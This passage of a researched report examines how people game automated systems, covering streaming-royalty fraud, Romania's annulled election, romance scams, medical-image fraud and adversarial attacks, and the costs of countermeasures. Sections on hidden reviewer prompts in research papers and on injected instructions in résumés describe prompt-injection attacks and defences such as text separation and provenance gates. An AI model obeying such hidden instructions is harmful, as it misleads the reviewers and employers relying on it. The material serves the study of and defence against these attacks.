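This estimate is reliable only if the sample of fakes is representative. A cheap seller's plays may be easier to catch than those of a manipulator who builds convincing accounts over several months. Plays that remain after a month might also disappear later. The method works for followers and likes too, but a researcher can't ethically test a dating app by releasing scammers on its users.

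A platform-wide figure would also be a poor measure of any one manipulator's power. In the simulations, all the fake users worked for one attacker. On a live service, fakes might make up 5% of accounts but work for thousands of separate customers, each with far too few to match the simulated attack.

The X-ray and scan experiments provide no figure comparable to the 1% for résumés, because researchers made all the fakes and alterations themselves.

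Such a figure would require something to compare each X-ray with. The résumé detectors could compare the visible page with the extracted text, but an altered X-ray contains only one image. An insurer could ask the hospital for the original file and check whether it matched the one submitted with the claim. Ordinary compression or cropping would cause some mismatches without any fraud. The check would also miss cases where a healthy person had sat for the X-ray in the patient's place, because the two files would match.

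Asking radiologists to look for fakes would not work if fakes were rare. If they performed as in Wang and colleagues' test, they would flag about 760 films in an archive of 10,000 with no fakes, and about 797 in an archive of the same size with 100 fakes. Chance could easily produce that difference.

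## Court cases, complaints and victims' accounts

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected millions of dollars in royalties on songs that automated accounts had played. On 6 October 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison For Super* (2026). He had pleaded guilty in March to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The case is unusually well documented for one of gaming because prosecutors quoted emails in which Smith calculated his income and discussed how to avoid detection.

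### Automated listeners and shared royalties

Music services usually set aside a percentage of their revenue for royalties and divide that pool according to each song's share of all plays. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes one such pool for songwriters and another for performers and record companies.

Suppose a service has $1 million to share out and its customers play songs 200 million times, so each play earns half a cent. An artist with 100,000 plays gets $500. If automated accounts add 2 million plays, the same $1 million has to cover 202 million plays. The artist now gets $495.05 and has no way of knowing why her payment fell, while whoever runs the automated accounts gets about $9,900.

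In October 2017, Smith emailed himself a calculation of what he could earn this way. He had 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes. At half a cent a play, that came to $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts.

Smith needed many songs, because a sudden rise in one song's plays would attract attention. He first used a music publicist's catalogue, and also tried selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough material. From 2018, the head of an AI music company supplied him with computer-generated songs, eventually hundreds of thousands. In June 2019, Smith reported 88 million plays so far and an income of about $110,000 a month.

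If the defendant spread a billion plays over tens of thousands of songs, each song would have between 10,000 and 100,000 plays, far too few to look like a hit. Prosecutors wrongly wrote that each would have only "a couple."

Smith wanted the services to pay him for his songs. Unlike the simulated attacks on recommenders, his scheme didn't need the services to recommend the songs to anyone, and a song that rose in the rankings might even have exposed him. His case shows that fake listeners can divert money on live services, but not that they can make a song popular.

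Smith didn't completely fool the fraud-detection software, but he kept finding ways to get paid. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a distribution company warned him about one song in March 2018, and in October it said it planned to withdraw all his releases. A streaming service concluded in 2019 that he had committed fraud. Smith denied it in writing each time, and the scheme continued until 2024.

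### How much Smith took, and from whom

Prosecutors alleged in 2024 that Smith had obtained more than $10 million. In an email that February, he said he had made $12 million from 4 billion plays since 2019. He has to pay back almost $8.1 million, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026). This is the best figure for his gains because it comes from the court's judgment.

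Other musicians probably lost slightly less than Smith took, because some of the money went back into the royalty pools they are paid from. He spent $1.3 million of his royalties on prepaid cards for the accounts' subscriptions, and services pay a share of subscription revenue into those pools.

Smith's lawyers claimed he had not really affected any artists or songwriters, which prosecutors and industry groups disputed (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). The lawyers called the harm to each artist negligible (Attack of the Fanboy, *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*). The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, replied that every fraudulent play had reduced the value of every genuine one.

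Both descriptions can be accurate. If the $8.1 million had come equally from 100,000 artists, each would have lost $81 over the whole period. In fact, everyone in a pool loses the same proportion, so the artists with the most genuine plays lose the most money, although a small loss may matter more to a little-known musician. The US Attorney also claimed that Smith had robbed fans. Fans paid the same subscription as before, but less of it went to the musicians they listened to.

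The prosecutors' most quoted comparison also needs care, because it covers only family plans on one service, YouTube Music. In April 2023, Smith's songs had 81 million plays from those plans, while Taylor Swift's entire catalogue had 9.3 million, as WFAE reports. Smith favoured family plans because they were cheaper, so the figures don't show that his songs had more plays than hers overall.

Prosecutors had asked for at least 46 months in prison, and the defence had asked for no prison time. Judge John Koeltl called the fraud "extremely serious" and stressed how long it had lasted. Smith also faces two years of supervision after his release. The indictment mentions several unnamed conspirators, including the head of the AI music company. Music Business Worldwide noted in its report on the guilty plea that nobody had disclosed the conspirators' legal status.

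Smith may be the first person in the United States to go to prison for streaming fraud. MusicRadar's *I betrayed the music community I care so much about* describes him simply as the first, but a Danish court gave a man an 18-month sentence in March 2024 for using automated plays on 689 tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide. An appeal court later increased the sentence.

### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

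Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election on 6 December 2024, two days before the final round. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had unexpectedly won the first round with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned heavily on TikTok and declared that he had spent nothing.

The president had just declassified intelligence reports describing a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and a TikTok user who had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. The intelligence services also accused TikTok of failing to label his videos as a candidate's, which allegedly let them spread more widely than his rivals'. TikTok denied treating him differently.

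If these reports are right, the campaign gamed TikTok's recommender much as fake listeners game a music service's, except that some of the activity came from real people. A check for automated accounts would not catch an influencer paid to praise a candidate, because her account and followers are genuine.

The judges concluded that the campaign had exploited social media algorithms, used undeclared money, misled voters and denied the candidates an equal chance. Critics have questioned whether the published evidence was strong enough to justify cancelling the election. The intelligence services suggested that a foreign state was involved and pointed to similarities with Russian operations, but they published little that an outsider could check.

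The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported in December 2024 that the tax authority had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate in the race. The party denied that it had meant to help Georgescu. The campaign had looked like foreign interference, but it may have started at least partly within Romania.

Nobody has established how many votes the promotion changed. View counts aren't enough to work this out, because some viewers already supported Georgescu, others watched him without voting for him, and many of his voters had reasons unrelated to TikTok. It is also hard to estimate how many views the organised accounts added, because genuine supporters were sharing his videos at the same time.

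In January 2025, the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, published a report on annulling elections. It advised courts to annul an election only in exceptional circumstances and not to rely solely on classified intelligence. It acknowledged that the effect of an online campaign is hard to prove.

In December 2024, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had done enough to limit the risks to Romania's election, including manipulation of its recommender. After the annulment, Romania held a new election in May 2025. The authorities had barred Georgescu from running, and Nicușor Dan won. The evidence for the annulment remains in dispute.

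### What romance scams cost

The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, received about 64,000 reports of romance scams for 2023, with losses of $1.14 billion. The FBI's complaint centre received about 17,800 complaints for the same year, with losses of about $650 million. For 2024, it recorded losses of about $670 million.

The two agencies collect complaints separately, so neither total covers all victims, and adding them together would count some people twice. The average loss reported to the FTC was about $18,000, but the median was $2,000. A small number of very large losses raises the average, so most victims who report a loss lose far less than $18,000.

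Bilz and colleagues mention one victim who lost £300,000. They also describe a "double hit", in which the victim loses both money and a relationship that had seemed real. According to research they cite, victims feel the emotional harm more strongly than the financial loss.

None of these totals shows how often scammers game dating apps, because a person can lose money to a scammer who never fooled an app. To fool an app, a scammer has to get through its checks on new accounts, get it to show his profile, or keep it from removing him. Many romance scams start on ordinary social networks, where the scammer can write to someone directly without a dating recommender suggesting him.

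Scammers can avoid removal by moving the conversation to another service, as swindlers on the Chinese dating site often did. Bilz and colleagues explain that scammers usually do this soon after the first contact and present the move as a sign of intimacy or exclusivity. By the time a scammer asks for money, the dating site may have nothing suspicious to detect.

The scammer's first request for money may be small, to find out whether the victim will pay, or so large that the scammer can appear reasonable by accepting less. The fraud can last months or years, until the victim runs out of money or realises what is happening.

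### The work of checking a suspect

Amirkhani, Krüger and colleagues (2026), in *When Suspicion Becomes Detection*, interviewed 24 victims of romance scams in Iran about how they became suspicious and what they did about it. The harms included lost money and possessions, coerced sexual acts or images, and emotional harm from the relationship. Iran bans dating apps, so the scammers approached people through other services. The study is therefore about scammers fooling people, and provides no evidence about how dating apps rank or remove profiles.

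Most of the victims became suspicious gradually. One woman's boyfriend claimed to be rich but said he couldn't afford to replace a broken phone, and sent her only one photograph a month. Another man claimed not to use Instagram, then sent a screenshot in which the app was visible. A third man disappeared for 19 days when his girlfriend threatened to leave him unless he sent a photograph.

Seven participants mentioned exaggerated affection or boasting, and several recalled remarkably early marriage proposals. At first this often seemed flattering. Each of these warning signs had an innocent explanation at the time, though they look obvious in a list.

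The victims put considerable effort into checking suspects. They searched for names, photographs and telephone numbers on several services, and looked for acquaintances who might know the person. Some invented stories or opened second accounts to test whether the suspect's answers were consistent. Others asked for identity documents, travel tickets or a video call. Scammers responded with excuses or forged evidence, and a convincing forgery could restore the victim's trust for a while, leaving them more exposed than before the check.

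Amirkhani and colleagues criticise earlier research for treating these checks as a rational precaution that carries fairly little risk. A person who demands proof risks insulting someone she loves, and finding out the truth means losing him. Some participants recognised the deception but stayed because they were emotionally dependent or hoped the man might marry them after all.

Shame made it harder to ask for help. Iranian law prohibits romantic relationships before marriage, and the researchers report that the authorities typically treat victims of such scams as offenders. In some families, a woman also risks violence if her relatives find out. Telling a friend can be one of the easiest ways to check a suspicion, but these risks could make it dangerous. Victims who did confide in someone sometimes got decisive help from friends, relatives, teachers or therapists, who could investigate for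 themselves and help the victim leave.

Shame also affects the evidence, because the researchers recruited mainly through an Instagram account about love and break-ups, and people who avoid the subject were less likely to take part. Everyone in the study had eventually realised that someone had deceived them, so their accounts can't show how many victims never find out. The legal risks are specific to Iran and a few similar countries, but victims elsewhere also stay silent out of embarrassment.

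### Regulators' actions against dating companies

In 2019, the FTC sued Match Group over its dating site Match.com. The allegations show how an account can fool a person without fooling the platform. People could join the site for free but needed a subscription to answer messages. The FTC alleged that the company sent free members advertisements saying that someone was interested in them, even when its software had already flagged that person's account as probably fraudulent. The company allegedly held back the same accounts' messages to paying members until it had finished its checks.

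If the allegation is true, the site's detector had caught the scammers, and the company still used their messages to sell subscriptions. The FTC counted 499,691 subscriptions that people bought between June 2016 and May 2018 within a day of receiving an advertisement about such a message. Some of them may have subscribed for other reasons, and the figure doesn't measure how many lost money to scammers.

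No court decided whether this happened. Match Group denied the claims, and in 2022 a judge dismissed the parts of the lawsuit about fraudulent messages, because American law protects websites from many claims about what their users write. In August 2025, the company agreed to pay $14 million to settle the rest, which concerned a misleading guarantee, difficult cancellation and the treatment of customers who disputed a charge, not the exposure of users to scammers.

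Dating companies sometimes create fake profiles themselves. JDI Dating, a British company, agreed in 2014 to pay $616,165 after the FTC accused it of using invented profiles to send messages to new members, who then had to pay to reply. A user who complains about a fake profile can therefore have been deceived by either a scammer or the service itself.

No court in these cases decided whether scammers benefit from the way an app ranks profiles. The main official evidence comes from the congressional investigation of Tinder.

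### False evidence in medicine

No court, regulator or hospital appears to have publicly confirmed an adversarial attack on an X-ray classifier in clinical use. There also appears to be no confirmed case of an insurer paying a claim because of an AI-generated scan. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such fraud doesn't happen. Few health systems let software decide alone, so attackers have had little opportunity, and a successful attack would look like an ordinary mistake.

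It would be almost as hard to discover that a healthy relative had taken a visa applicant's place at the X-ray appointment. Officials in the receiving country might become suspicious if the applicant later fell ill with tuberculosis, but people can develop the disease after a clear X-ray. Investigators would need a newer film of the applicant to compare with the one on file.

The confirmed frauds used simpler methods. Scott Charmoli, a Wisconsin dentist, deliberately damaged his patients' teeth with a drill, X-rayed the damage, and sent the images to insurers as evidence that the patients needed crowns. A federal court sentenced him to 54 months in prison in 2022.

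Charmoli's X-rays were authentic images of the right patient's broken teeth, and a perfect classifier would have confirmed the damage. He lied about when the damage had happened and who had caused it. An insurer could have become suspicious only by comparing many claims, which would have shown that he fitted crowns far more often than other dentists in the state.

In 2005, a federal court in Texas was handling lawsuits by about 10,000 people who claimed to have silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing in silica dust. Judge Janis Graham Jack found that 12 doctors had diagnosed nearly all of the more than 9,000 plaintiffs who had provided details of their diagnosis. Most of the plaintiffs had never been patients of these doctors. Screening companies working with law firms had arranged the X-rays and readings.

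More than half of the plaintiffs claiming silicosis had previously claimed to have asbestosis. Few people have both diseases, and the two look different on an X-ray. In some cases the same doctor had diagnosed a worker with asbestosis for one lawsuit and silicosis for another. The judge wrote that the diagnoses were "manufactured for money". She sent most of the lawsuits back to state courts because her court had no jurisdiction over them, so her findings did not decide each person's claim, and some of the plaintiffs may really have been ill.

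The organisers could choose the readers and paid for readings that supported a claim, so nobody had to alter an X-ray. Joseph Gitlin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University had measured a similar effect in asbestos litigation. Doctors working for the plaintiffs' lawyers had reported abnormalities on 96% of 492 chest X-rays. Six independent readers, who did not know where the films came from, found abnormalities in 4.5% of their readings of the same films.

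Software would remove part of this problem, because a classifier gives the same film the same score whoever is paying. But if the claimant's side could choose the product or set the threshold, it could try several combinations and submit only the result it liked. An insurer or court can prevent this by choosing both itself.

### Hidden prompts in research papers

In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 research papers, most of them about computer science. The authors, who worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, had made the text white or extremely small. Typical instructions told the model to write only a positive review or not to mention any weaknesses.

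One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by giving papers to a chatbot. That explanation makes sense for an instruction that would expose the chatbot, for instance by making it include an unusual phrase, but it doesn't fit well with a request for praise, which helps the author only if nobody notices. Another author admitted that the text was inappropriate and planned to withdraw a paper from a conference.

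The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference, responded that hiding an instruction to get a favourable review was scientific misconduct. They had forbidden reviewers to use language models to write reviews, but did not accept this as an excuse, since an author who expects a reviewer to break the rule is still trying to gain from it.

Nikkei's discovery proves that researchers tried to influence automated reviews, but not that any succeeded. The papers were preprints, which authors post online before or during peer review. Reviews are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer used a chatbot, whether the chatbot followed the instruction, or whether the paper deserved its rating anyway. When Collu and colleagues tested a similar request for praise on GPT-4o, it had little effect.

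The 17 papers also don't measure how common the practice is. Anyone can search public preprints for a telltale phrase, but only the organisers can search privately submitted papers. A search for instructions would also miss hidden false evidence, which was by far the more common kind of hidden text in résumés.

### What the records overstate and miss

Public records make gaming look more spectacular than it usually is, because prosecutors have limited time and choose large cases with good evidence. Someone who buys a few thousand plays for his own song is unlikely to appear in court, although there may be far more people like him than like Smith. The records may also make manipulators look careless, since Smith was convicted partly because of emails that a more cautious person would not have written.

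Lawsuits also tend to exaggerate the role of new technology. The US Attorney's office described Smith's offence as exploiting "super intelligence", its term for artificial intelligence. The songs were computer-generated, but in 2017, before he started using them, he had already planned for an income of $1.2 million a year. The fraud depended just as much on false names, paid helpers and denials to the companies that questioned him.

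Court records and complaints are most likely to leave out harm that the victim can't see. A songwriter doesn't know that her payment should have been $5 higher, a job applicant doesn't learn that someone who hid text in a résumé took her place on a shortlist, and an honest dater doesn't know that his profile appears less often because a scammer's appears more. None of them knows to complain, so a count of complaints will include people who lost their savings but leave out these smaller and perhaps more numerous losses.

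Many discoveries also stay private. An insurer can refuse a suspicious claim without reporting it to the police, and a music service can delete an account without naming its owner. Publishing the details might teach others how to cheat, or embarrass a company whose checks failed. Even when a case becomes public, the methods may be years old. Smith began his scheme in 2017 and was sentenced nine years later, so someone who started gaming a system with today's tools might not appear in a court record until the 2030s.

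## Trials of countermeasures and what they cost honest people

Every defence against gaming also applies to honest people, who usually far outnumber the cheats. Some defences wrongly flag honest people as cheats, and others take up their time or reduce their privacy.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and people have gamed 100 of them, or 1%. A detector that catches 90% of the gamed cases and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones would flag 90 gamed cases and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be right.

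If the operator automatically rejects everyone the detector flags, it turns away five or six honest people for each cheat it rejects, and ten cheats still get through. The detector is right 95% of the time, but one that never flagged anybody would be right 99% of the time.

A flag is still a good reason to look again, because it raises the chance of gaming from 1% to 15%. If a reviewer checks all 585 flagged cases and correctly judges nine in ten of both the gamers and the honest people, she rejects 81 gamers and about 50 honest people, so 62% of her rejections are correct. This works only if she has other evidence, because a reviewer who reacts to the same odd formatting as the software will repeat its mistakes.

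Appeals are a weaker remedy than review before rejection. If half of the 495 honest people appeal and all of them win, about 250 remain rejected, still far more than the 90 cheats. Some don't appeal because they never learn why the system rejected them. A dating user who can't log in knows at once, but a job applicant may hear nothing. An appeal also needs evidence that the detector didn't have, such as a hospital's original file or a university's confirmation of a degree.

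### Training classifiers on attacked images

In *adversarial training*, developers attack each image during training and adjust the network until it gives the right answer anyway. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, write the goal as

choose θ to minimise the average of max *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ), where no pixel of δ exceeds ε.

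Here θ is the network's internal numbers, δ is the change to image *x*, and *L* is the loss for the correct label *y*. The maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause with a change within the limit ε, and the developer looks for the θ that makes this loss as small as possible.

This discourages a network from relying on thousands of faint clues that an attacker can easily reverse. But Mouton, Rabe and colleagues showed in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) that faint clues can be informative. They gave each training image a random label and altered the image until an ordinary network agreed with that label. To a radiologist, the images would have looked unaltered but wrongly labelled. Yet a new network that learned only from these images scored 81.6% on real chest X-rays with their true labels, where guessing would give 50%, so it must have learned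 from the faint clues.

Adversarial training lowered the tested networks' accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points on five kinds of medical image. In a clinic with equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, that would mean 20 to 120 more wrong answers per 1,000 honest patients. On chest X-rays, the adversarially trained network scored 83.7% on unaltered films and 73.9% under a strong attack that cut ordinary networks' accuracy to about 0%. Adversarial training also took roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. The images were only 32 pixels wide, so the figures may differ for full-sized films.

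Adversarial training can also benefit honest patients. On all of the five tasks except chest X-rays, the adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones when images were blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded.

*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) also reports that such methods usually reduce accuracy on unaltered images. But *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) found no significant loss in a network that judges the quality of CT images. Han and colleagues found no overall loss on chest X-rays when they trained a network on 191,027 films using a modified method. The network kept one set of scaling numbers for genuine images and another for attacked ones, so that learning about attacks interfered less with learning about disease.

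Han and colleagues found exceptions to the preserved accuracy, and these matter for screening. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate and less stable on pneumonia, which was present in only 2.4% of the collection. On 22,433 films from another source, the modified network was slightly worse than an ordinary one at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. Han and colleagues attribute the preserved accuracy to the scaling numbers for genuine images. An operator doesn't know whether a new film is genuine, so it is unclear whether the network could be equally accurate and fully robust on the same film.

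*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves a limit on the greatest distance between a robust classifier's boundary and the boundary that makes the fewest possible errors. The theorem covers classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary between two classes. The distance is at most proportional to ε, the size of the change an attacker is allowed to make, in well-behaved cases, and to √ε in others. Cutting ε to a quarter therefore cuts the limit to a quarter or a half, respectively. This is encouraging for small changes, but the distance doesn't measure how many patients would be misdiagnosed, and a real network trained on limited data may do worse.

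### One pattern after retraining

Retraining has been much less successful against universal patterns, each of which works on many films. Hirano and colleagues calculated ten patterns to fool their pneumonia network, added them to half of the training films and trained the network further. They repeated this five times, with new patterns each time. Afterward, a new pattern changed the network's answer on 46.7% of test films, down from 81.7% before the retraining.

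That improvement may have given no protection against someone hiding pneumonia. After retraining, the network under attack classified most films as normal, and only about half of the test films were diseased. If nearly all the changed answers went from "pneumonia" to "normal", the pattern still caused more than nine in ten diseased films to be classified as normal.

The same laboratory had more success with a COVID-19 classifier. Hirano and colleagues report that retraining lowered the rate for patterns meant to cause any error to 22.1%, while accuracy on unaltered films stayed near 90%. In the pneumonia study, however, which covered skin, retina and chest images, they concluded that retraining made networks more robust to universal patterns in very few cases. A developer's report of robustness to one kind of attack therefore does not establish robustness to another.

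### Detecting altered images

A hospital can try to remove attacked images before the classifier reads them, instead of making the classifier robust. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on scans for cancer. The test images were half genuine and half attacked. The table shows the share that the classifier got right.

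| Defence | Chest CT | Mammograms | Brain MRI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

Neither approach was always better, and using both usually gave a result in between. The detector's figures leave out the attacked images it caught but count as errors the genuine images it wrongly removed. Someone still has to read every removed image, so the detector saves less work than its score suggests.

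The detectors missed many very small changes. Joel and colleagues point out that such changes are also less likely to alter the diagnosis. But an attacker needs only one image with a change small enough to escape the detector and large enough to alter the diagnosis.

### Signing images at capture

A digital signature can reveal that an X-ray has been altered without anyone having to judge how it looks. When the X-ray machine takes an image, it calculates a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single pixel makes the check fail. RSNA recommends attaching signatures linked to the technologist who took the image, as well as invisible watermarks that carry identity data. The *Radiology* study behind this recommendation tested readers rather than signatures.

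Signatures would stop someone from altering an X-ray on its way to an insurer or passing off a generated one as a hospital's. If the signed data include the patient's identity, they would also stop a claimant from submitting a stranger's file. They would not stop a healthy cousin from sitting for the X-ray in someone else's place, and the Wisconsin dentist's pictures of teeth he had drilled would have carried valid signatures.

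If a visa office accepted only signed X-rays, an honest applicant from a poor district where the clinic has old equipment might have to travel to another clinic for a second X-ray. Routine compression and cropping also break a signature, so hospitals would have to keep the originals. A missing signature is therefore a reason to ask for the original file, but weak evidence of fraud.

### Limiting the influence of new and linked accounts

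Recommenders can tolerate some fake accounts if each has little influence. In the earlier example, two fake accounts raised Maria's predicted rating of a song from 2.0 to 3.2. If the service gives new accounts a quarter of the normal weight, the prediction rises only to

(2 + 2 + 2 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 5) / 3.5 = 2.4.

If the service also recognises that one person controls both accounts and counts them as a single new account, the prediction is 2.2.

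A patient manipulator can wait for accounts to age, or buy old ones. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The Influence Limiter*, proposed making accounts earn their influence by giving ratings that improve predictions for other people. They proved that an attacker with a limited number of accounts can then do only limited harm. However, the recommender also ignores some useful ratings from honest newcomers. This could hurt new musicians most, since many of their first fans may have new accounts too.

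Links between accounts can also reveal fakes. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, ranked accounts on the Spanish social network Tuenti. Their method spreads trust from known genuine users through friendships, and little of it reaches fakes that have few friendships with genuine users. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of those that staff inspected under Tuenti's existing system of user reports. The method would probably work less well on dating services, where attractive scammers receive many messages from genuine users. People who share a flat or an internet connection may also look linked without doing anything wrong.

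Music services can reduce the reward for fake plays without accusing anybody by dividing each subscriber's fee only among the songs that subscriber played. An account could then never return more than its own fee. Smith's accounts each played about 636 songs a day, which would earn about $95 a month at half a cent a play. SoundCloud adopted a version of this method for independent artists in 2021. The change also moves money between honest musicians, because artists whose fans play music all day lose some of their share.

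### Checking faces on dating apps

Tinder's Face Check asks a user to record a short video of their face. Software checks that a live person is present, compares the face with the profile photos and looks for the same face on other accounts. This makes stolen photos less useful and helps stop banned scammers from coming back.

In October 2025, Tinder reported that exposure to bad actors had fallen by 60% where it used Face Check, and that reports of bad actors had fallen by 40%. These figures have not been independently audited. Tinder can count exposure only to the accounts it eventually identifies, and reports may fall because scams become harder to recognise. Still, both measures fell, and the way Face Check works makes some improvement plausible.

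A face check doesn't establish a person's intentions, so a swindler can pass it with his own face. People who lure dates to overpriced restaurants have to show their own faces anyway. A generated video can also defeat the check. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) describes attackers who used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese government facial-recognition system and obtained $77 million through false invoices.

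Honest users have to hand over biometric data, and some will fail the check because of poor lighting, an old camera or a changed appearance. If the check wrongly rejected 1% of honest users, it would stop 10,000 in every million. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2019 that the error rates of many face-matching programs differed between demographic groups, so some groups may be wrongly rejected more often than others. Users who fail need another way to prove who they are, and it must be no easier for scammers to cheat than the original check.

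### Keeping applicants' text apart from instructions

An employer can put a résumé inside clearly marked boundaries and tell the language model to treat everything within them as data. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compared this separation with filters that clean the text before the model reads it. One filter keeps only visible text, another repairs disguised characters, and a third removes wording that resembles an instruction.

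The benchmark consists of 104 invented résumés, 72 of which contain an instruction. Half of the instructions use familiar wording, and half are paraphrased to evade the filter. An attack counts as successful if the program follows the instruction, raises the score by more than 10 points out of 100, or moves the applicant into the top category.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
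| Removing instructions only | 61.1% |
| Keeping visible text only | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Separation only | 0% |
| Filters and separation | 0% |

The zeros are weak evidence that separation works. The résumés went to a simulated screener, a program written never to follow instructions inside the boundaries, so separation could not have failed. Barach acknowledges that a real model would sometimes follow them. The results for the filters are more informative because they show paraphrased instructions getting past a filter built to catch them.

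Tests on real models support that warning. When Wang and colleagues marked off the persuasive comments that had misled the decision model Jev, the markers blocked 43 of 75 attacks. On another model, they blocked only five of 57. The markers worked less well on Jev when attackers rewrote their comments to get around them, reducing successful attacks only from 20 to 14. The comments argued for a wrong answer instead of giving orders, so marking off text might work better against plain instructions.

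Separation also doesn't stop false evidence, which made up over 90% of the hidden text in real résumés. Keeping only visible text would help more, because it removes a hidden list of skills whatever the list contains. It also doesn't reject anyone. A mistake would cut only a few words from an honest applicant's résumé, though these could be important if the program mistakes white text on a dark sidebar for hidden text. Barach's version doesn't yet handle PDF or word-processor files, which limits its use for ordinary applications.

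His detector, which works separately from these filters, caught 68 of the 72 manipulated résumés and flagged none of the 32 clean ones. The four it missed all contained paraphrased instructions in visible text that a recruiter could notice. But a sample of 32 clean résumés can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 9%. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 applicants cheated, the detector would flag about 890 honest people and at most 100 cheaters. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to human reviewers instead of rejecting them, and notes that the tools an applicant has can cause unusual formatting.

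### Recording the source of each entry

Wang and colleagues' own defence, the Provenance Gate, records who supplied each piece of text and lets only authorised sources change a decision. It has the model decide again without the outsiders' comments. If the two answers differ, the gate keeps the second and reports the attempt.

In the test on Jev, the gate stopped all 75 attacks, while four defences based on instructions or markers stopped between 41% and 57%. The gate was bound to succeed because it never lets the comments count. But it depends on correct labels, and it fails if an outsider can write directly into the main record or take over an authorised account.

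Changes from authorised sources can also cause trouble, so the gate uses the model to check whether each one changes the facts or is an attempt to change the rule, and sends apparent rule changes to a person. The smallest model wrongly held up 45.5% of legitimate updates, another held up 6.2%, and Jev held up none. These rates come from only 18 invented records. The gate also holds back an outsider's comment even when it points out a genuine mistake, so an honest person who wants to correct the record must first persuade an authorised reviewer.

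A hiring system can't ignore the main document an applicant submits, because it would then have nothing to judge. An employer could instead count a degree only after the university confirms it. Such checks would address false evidence directly, but they would slow every application and be hardest on people with foreign degrees, informal work or former employers that have closed.

### Whether ordinary controls can do more

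Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations should first use ordinary controls, such as restricted access, identity checks, audits and digital signatures. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy *A* with a robust one that is less accurate by *z*, when a share *p* of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that none fools the robust one, which still makes its usual errors. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

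*z* = *A* × *p*.

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacked, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. A loss of two percentage points, the smallest that Mouton and colleagues report, would put it below that threshold.

The answer changes if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake. Under the same assumptions, a two-point loss is worthwhile once an attack does about 2.1 times as much harm, and a 12-point loss once it does about 14 times as much. An insurer might well accept that trade-off for an expensive operation. But the insurer gains from stopping a fraud, while the patient is harmed by a misdiagnosis, much as qualified people bear the social burden of a stricter threshold.

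Random audits are more likely to catch professional cheats than people who cheat once. Suppose an insurer fully checks 2% of claims, chosen at random. Someone who submits one false claim has a 2% chance of being checked, but a clinic that submits 200 has a 98% chance of having at least one checked. Audits also give a rough estimate of how common gaming is, and an honest person's chance of being audited doesn't depend on their formatting or equipment. Audits work only if the auditor gets independent evidence.

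Penalties can make audits a stronger deterrent. Identity checks and limits on attempts also make it harder to learn about a model by trial and error. In research that Raff and colleagues cite, attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 100% for those with complete knowledge.

These controls are weakest where anyone can submit inputs remotely. Raff and colleagues themselves consider attacks through open access realistic, because an attacker can send inputs and learn from the answers. A limit of five attempts does little to stop someone with a thousand accounts, and a fine does little to deter a scam compound in a country that won't prosecute. Asking for a credit card would keep out some cheats, but also honest people who don't have one. In these cases, a more robust model may be worth its drawbacks because the operator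 has few other ways to discourage cheating.

Customers who have a copy of the software create a similar problem. Raff and colleagues describe researchers who studied the antivirus program Cylance and found text that made malicious files pass as safe. Because the company couldn't stop customers from examining the product, Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable answers. They also recommend robustness for governments, banks and companies whose models other organisations use. A government that lets software read visa X-rays from distant clinics would have good reason to consider a robust model.

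Their analysis fits recommenders less well. They consider corrupting training data unrealistic, mainly because an attacker would have to alter a company's stored records, but anyone who opens an account on a music service and plays songs adds to its training data.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against corrupted training data and adversarial examples. The Act sets no minimum score, so a provider can weigh robustness against accuracy.

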